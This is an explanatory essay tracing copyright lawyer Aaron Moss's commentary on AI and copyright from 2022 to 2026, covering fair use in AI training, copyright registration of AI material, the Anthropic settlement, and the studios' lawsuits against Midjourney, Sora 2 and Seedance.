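The 2022 post begins with a dispute over a poster on a film set. In the late 1990s, when Moss was barely out of law school, a senior partner handed him a letter accusing a director, an advertising agency and a theme park of copyright infringement because their commercial showed a panda poster, out of focus, on a child's bedroom wall. "Nobody cleared the panda," the partner muttered. Moss thought the law arguably didn't require permission for such a brief glimpse, but the two sides settled before anyone sued.

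Producers were nervous at the time because, almost a month after the release of the film *12 Monkeys*, a judge had barred further showings of a scene with a chair that resembled an artist's drawing. Moss wrote that the wish to avoid such lawsuits had created a "clearance culture", in which producers pay for permission whether or not they need it. He suggested AI as a cheaper option for scenes that need a panda but not a particular one. *Using AI Artwork To Avoid Copyright Infringement* (2022), a repost by his former firm, Greenberg Glusker, includes an image of two hugging pandas that he made with OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2.

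Moss then asked whether the pictures might infringe someone's copyright. He borrowed the distinction between inputs and outputs from Andrés Guadamuz, who writes the blog *TechnoLlama*. A developer may infringe by copying works to train a model, and the model's output may infringe if it resembles a protected work.

Moss compared training AI models to Google Books. Google had scanned millions of books without permission to build a search tool that showed users only short extracts, and in 2015 the Second Circuit held that this was fair use. Moss reasoned that AI developers also copied works to find patterns rather than to enjoy their creative expression. He wrote that training was "arguably" even more transformative than Google's scanning because image generators, unlike Google, never showed users the originals, though no court had yet ruled on the question.

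Moss thought outputs mattered more to someone using the tools. The question for an output was whether it was substantially similar to the protected expression in an existing picture. He made a painting of a rabbit in pyjamas reading in bed and ran it through Google Lens, which searches for similar images. The search found other cartoon rabbits with books, but anyone may use that idea, and none of the pictures shared the expression in his.

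The search is a sensible precaution but a weak legal test, because it can miss a picture that isn't online and can't separate the protected parts of a work from the rest, which a court must do. Moss also relied on OpenAI's statement that DALL·E 2 no longer reproduced its training images, with the condition "assuming the truthfulness of OpenAI's documentation".

His next example showed another limit of the search, since a picture can infringe copyright without matching any earlier picture. He asked Stable Diffusion, a rival image generator, for "mickey mouse as a lawyer sitting at a desk". The picture was new, but he had "no question" that using it commercially would infringe Disney's copyright in the character.

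Moss advised readers to describe styles in general terms, such as "claymation", and to leave copyrighted characters and other people's pictures out of their prompts. He also advised them to save each prompt and check that the tool's terms allowed commercial use. He said anyone who wanted to imitate a particular artist and be "totally safe" should choose one who had been dead at least 70 years. This tip is a bit too simple, because US copyright in works published before 1978 can last 95 years from publication.

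### Registering films made with AI

Moss warned in 2022 that people who used purely AI-generated art might have "no legal recourse" if others copied it. The Copyright Office was refusing to register works without a human author, and a challenge to that policy was already in court. He thought a work should be protected if an artist used an AI image only as a starting point and then refined it.

In "What Copyright's 'Unclaimable Material' Rules Mean for Hollywood's Use of AI" (August 2023), Moss covered the difficulty studios face when a film is mostly human work but includes some AI material. The Copyright Office treats the AI parts as unclaimable material, which the applicant must exclude when registering copyright.

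That October he discussed the problem with Bloomberg Law, in comments that appear in Greenberg Glusker's *Writers Guild AI Deal Pushes Studios Down New Copyright Path* (2023). Moss said studios had to disclaim any AI material that was "more than de minimis" (more than a trivial amount), or a defendant in a later lawsuit could try to invalidate the registration. Studios already kept records of what their copyright did not cover, such as historical facts and source material, and would now need to track AI material too. Bloomberg Law also reported that Moss had clients who used AI for set decoration.

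Computer scientist Stephen Thaler's challenge, which Moss had mentioned in 2022, ended in March 2026. Thaler had tried to register an artwork with his AI system as the only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case, which left the rulings against him in place, according to ArtsJournal's *The Supreme Court Just Unleashed the Era of Radioactive Artist IP* (2026). The result supports Moss's warning about purely AI-generated art. But Thaler had conceded that no human was involved, so his case didn't settle how much a person must contribute. Moss titled his post of 8 March "Thaler Is Dead. Now for the AI Copyright Questions That Actually Matter."

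### From the artists' lawsuit to the Copyright Office's report

In July 2023, Moss commented on an early lawsuit over AI training. A group of artists had sued Stability AI, which makes Stable Diffusion, and other companies. Judge William Orrick was unconvinced by their claims but willing to let them try again. In remarks to World IP Review, reprinted in Greenberg Glusker's *'An uphill battle'* (2023), Moss said this willingness suggested that some of the claims might be plausible. He also expected Orrick to hold the artists to "well-established copyright standards", even though the technology was new.

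In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas held in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* that Ross's use of Thomson Reuters's legal material to train an AI research tool was not fair use. Crowell & Moring's *AI Companies Prevail in Path-Breaking Decisions on Fair Use* explains that the tool competed directly with Thomson Reuters's own product. Moss predicted that courts in generative AI cases would give the ruling "plenty of second looks", according to the summary above his post in Greenberg Glusker's *AI Training, Fair Use, And The Burdens Of Being First* (2025).

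The Copyright Office released its 108-page report on AI training on 9 May 2025. Two days later, Moss (2025) published *Five Takeaways from the Copyright Office's Controversial New AI Report*, which explained what the report meant for pending lawsuits. The *Journal of the Copyright Society* reprinted the post in full, which is good evidence that specialists are interested in the blog. Moss is a member of the society.

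Most of the post summarises the Office's views. The Office thought that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could count as a copy of a work if the model could reproduce that work almost word for word. Moss pointed out that a company that merely adapted or deployed someone else's model might then also be liable.

The Office tied fair use to what people do with a finished model. It considered training on books to build a content moderation tool "highly transformative". Training on recordings to generate new music was only "modestly transformative", because the new music would serve the same audience. The Office also rejected the argument that training merely extracts patterns and so does not use a work's expression. Moss had made a similar argument in 2022. In his 2025 post he described the Office's objection without endorsing it or mentioning his earlier view.

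Moss gave his own opinion more directly on market dilution. Suppose a developer trains a model on a novelist's romances, and readers start buying AI-written romances instead of hers. None of the new books copies her plots or sentences, but she still loses sales. The Copyright Office thought this loss could count against fair use. Moss called the theory "legally untested" and wrote that no court had yet adopted it as a reason to deny fair use. He thought it might be the part of the report most vulnerable to rejection.

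Deadline and Bloomberg Law used different parts of Moss's analysis of the Copyright Office's AI report. According to MSK, Deadline quoted his description of the report as an "often forceful" rebuttal to sweeping fair use defences, along with his doubt that courts would follow it. Bloomberg Law published his objection to the dilution theory, the argument that might help authors most. Helping a copier enter the market for the same type of work "doesn't typically weigh against fair use", he said in MSK's *Aaron Moss Quoted in Bloomberg Law on Copyright Office's AI Report* (2025).

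### Two judges and a settlement

Six weeks later, two federal judges in northern California ruled in favor of AI companies over the training of their models. On 23 June 2025, William Alsup held that Anthropic's training of its model Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative". On 25 June, Vince Chhabria called Meta's training of its Llama models "highly transformative", according to White & Case's *Two California District Judges Rule That Using Books to Train AI*.

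Judge Alsup held that Anthropic had infringed by downloading pirated books to build a permanent library, even though training on books was fair use, while Judge Chhabria cared less about where Meta had got its copies. The Global Legal Post's *Anthropic, Meta fair use rulings in AI training expose judicial split* describes how they also disagreed about market dilution. Alsup compared the authors' complaint to a fear that teaching children to write would create competitors. Chhabria took the theory seriously but found that the authors suing Meta had not produced enough evidence for it.

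Moss told Bloomberg Law that Alsup's ruling was "a clear win for developers" and a possible "roadmap" for training models lawfully. He said that if a model's output was not substantially similar to a book, competition from works in the same style was "not a harm that is compensable". MSK presents this as his account of Alsup's reasoning, though it is consistent with what he had said about the Copyright Office in May. After Chhabria's ruling, he told the Los Angeles Times that it was "too early" to say which side would win. He wrote about the split in a 29 June post, "Apprentice or Adversary? Judges Split on AI and Copyright".

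*Two Judges, Same District, Opposite Conclusions* (2025), from the technology blog Techdirt, was harsher. It argued that the judges had fixated on "their personal bugbears" instead of the fundamental questions, and that they couldn't both be right. Moss's reading is more useful because he found practical guidance for developers in Alsup's ruling. "Opposite conclusions" exaggerates the conflict, since neither judge found training itself unlawful on the evidence before him. But Techdirt was right that the disagreement over market harm was serious. If Chhabria's approach prevailed, a developer who followed Alsup's guidance could still lose to authors with better sales evidence.

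The two rulings partly supported Moss's Google Books comparison, because both judges found training transformative. Moss also doubted the dilution theory. No judge had yet denied fair use on that basis, but Chhabria was more open to the theory than Moss had suggested courts would be.

Moss's view of AI training seems to have become more conditional since 2022, but he hasn't clearly reversed it. In the panda post, he considered images scraped from the open web and didn't mention pirated collections. By June 2025, he was stressing the difference between books a company had obtained lawfully and books it had pirated.

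That difference soon became expensive for Anthropic, which agreed in September 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to *Anthropic reaches $1.5 Billion settlement with authors in landmark copyright case* (Nolan, 2025). Two days after the news, Moss published "Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Speeding Ticket". Corporate Counsel, a magazine for company lawyers, later quoted the blog as calling the sum "a parking ticket" and a "rounding error". Moss wrote that for Silicon Valley, infringement "isn't so much an existential threat as a line item", a remark MSK reprinted in *Aaron Moss Quoted in Corporate Counsel on Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2025).

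Moss compared the payment with Anthropic's valuation of $183 billion, of which it was less than 1%. But it was also more than a tenth of the $13 billion the company had just raised from investors. His argument would be stronger if he compared the payment with what Anthropic might have lost at trial. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, or about $75 billion for 500,000 works.

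A judge gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026, according to *Copyright Claimholders' Class Action Against Anthropic*, a page by the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser. The settlement resolved claims over how Anthropic acquired the books, so it did not overturn Alsup's decision on training.

### Midjourney, Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

The studios' lawsuits shifted attention from how AI models are trained to what they produce. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, and Moss published "Why the Studios' Midjourney Lawsuit Is Different" four days later. According to The Illusion of More's *Major Film Studios File Copyright Suit Against Midjourney*, he argued that the case stood out from about 40 others because the studios had so much visual evidence of copying. Simple prompts produced images of Darth Vader aboard a Star Wars ship, with lighting and scenery like the films'.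 The Illusion of More agreed with Moss that artists in earlier cases had relied more on claims about training than on obvious copies in the output.

The evidence against Midjourney also weakens part of his 2022 argument. It is harder to defend training by arguing that users never see the originals if they can get such close imitations. Moss had already recognised this problem with his Mickey Mouse prompt, but he treated it then as a risk for the user, whereas Disney and Universal were suing Midjourney itself.

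OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 at the end of September 2025 with an opt-out policy, under which copyright owners had to tell the company if they didn't want their material used. Copyright normally requires the user to ask first. Moss wrote three posts on Sora in four days. He tested the tool and found that it blocked some famous characters but generated others. Slate used his findings in an article on AI and Hollywood, according to MSK's *Aaron Moss Featured in Slate and Puck on OpenAI's Sora 2* (2025). Moss also noticed that Sora's "cameo" feature gave individuals more control over their own likenesses than studios had over their characters.

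In an interview with Puck, a news outlet that covers Hollywood, Moss discussed whether OpenAI might be provoking lawsuits as part of its business strategy. He also doubted that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act would protect the company as well as it protects other online services. The statute protects passive platforms from liability for what their users upload, but Sora makes the videos itself. OpenAI soon backed away from its opt-out policy, which Moss covered in a 4 October post titled "Sora, Not Sorry: OpenAI Backtracks on Opt-Out Copyright Policy".

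By December he was telling Bloomberg that Hollywood recognised "you can't put the genie back in the bottle" and that lawsuits took a long time. The article also recommended negotiating limits and finding good uses for the technology, but MSK's *Aaron Moss Quoted in Bloomberg on AI's Impact on Hollywood* (2025) gives that advice without quotation marks, so it may be the reporter's conclusion rather than his.

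The dispute resumed in February 2026, when the Chinese company ByteDance launched its video generator Seedance 2.0. Moss published "Meet Seedance 2.0, Hollywood's Newest AI Copyright Headache" on 16 February. Four days later, the Motion Picture Association sent ByteDance its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company, demanding that it stop infringing members' copyrights, as reported in Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). Disney, Netflix and other studios had already sent their own letters.

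### Who presses the button

The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* on 25 March 2026 made it more important to know who legally makes an AI image. Sony and other music companies had sued the internet provider Cox over its subscribers' piracy. The Court narrowed contributory infringement, one of the rules that can make a company liable for its customers' copying. Lawyers at Arnold & Porter expected the decision to have "profound implications" for generative AI companies (*Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox*, 2026).

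If a Midjourney user asks for Darth Vader, the studios could argue that the user made the infringing copy and Midjourney helped, but that argument is harder to win after *Cox*. They could instead argue that Midjourney made the copy itself and is directly liable. Midjourney would likely invoke the volitional conduct doctrine, which judges developed for automated systems. In a well-known case about a cable company's remote recording service, the Second Circuit held that the customer who pressed record, not the company that ran the machine, made the copy.

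After *Cox*, Moss wrote that this doctrine "may shape the next phase of AI litigation", which he described as a fight over outputs. *Pressing the Reset Button on Volitional Conduct* (2026), from the copyright blog Copyhype, quoted him in June and agreed that the question was urgent. It argued that courts should drop the button test because a company that designs and runs an automated system also helps to cause the copying. In the quoted passage, Moss identifies the issue but doesn't take a side. His earlier comments to Puck about Sora came closer to Copyhype's position, since he stressed that OpenAI's tool produced the material itself.
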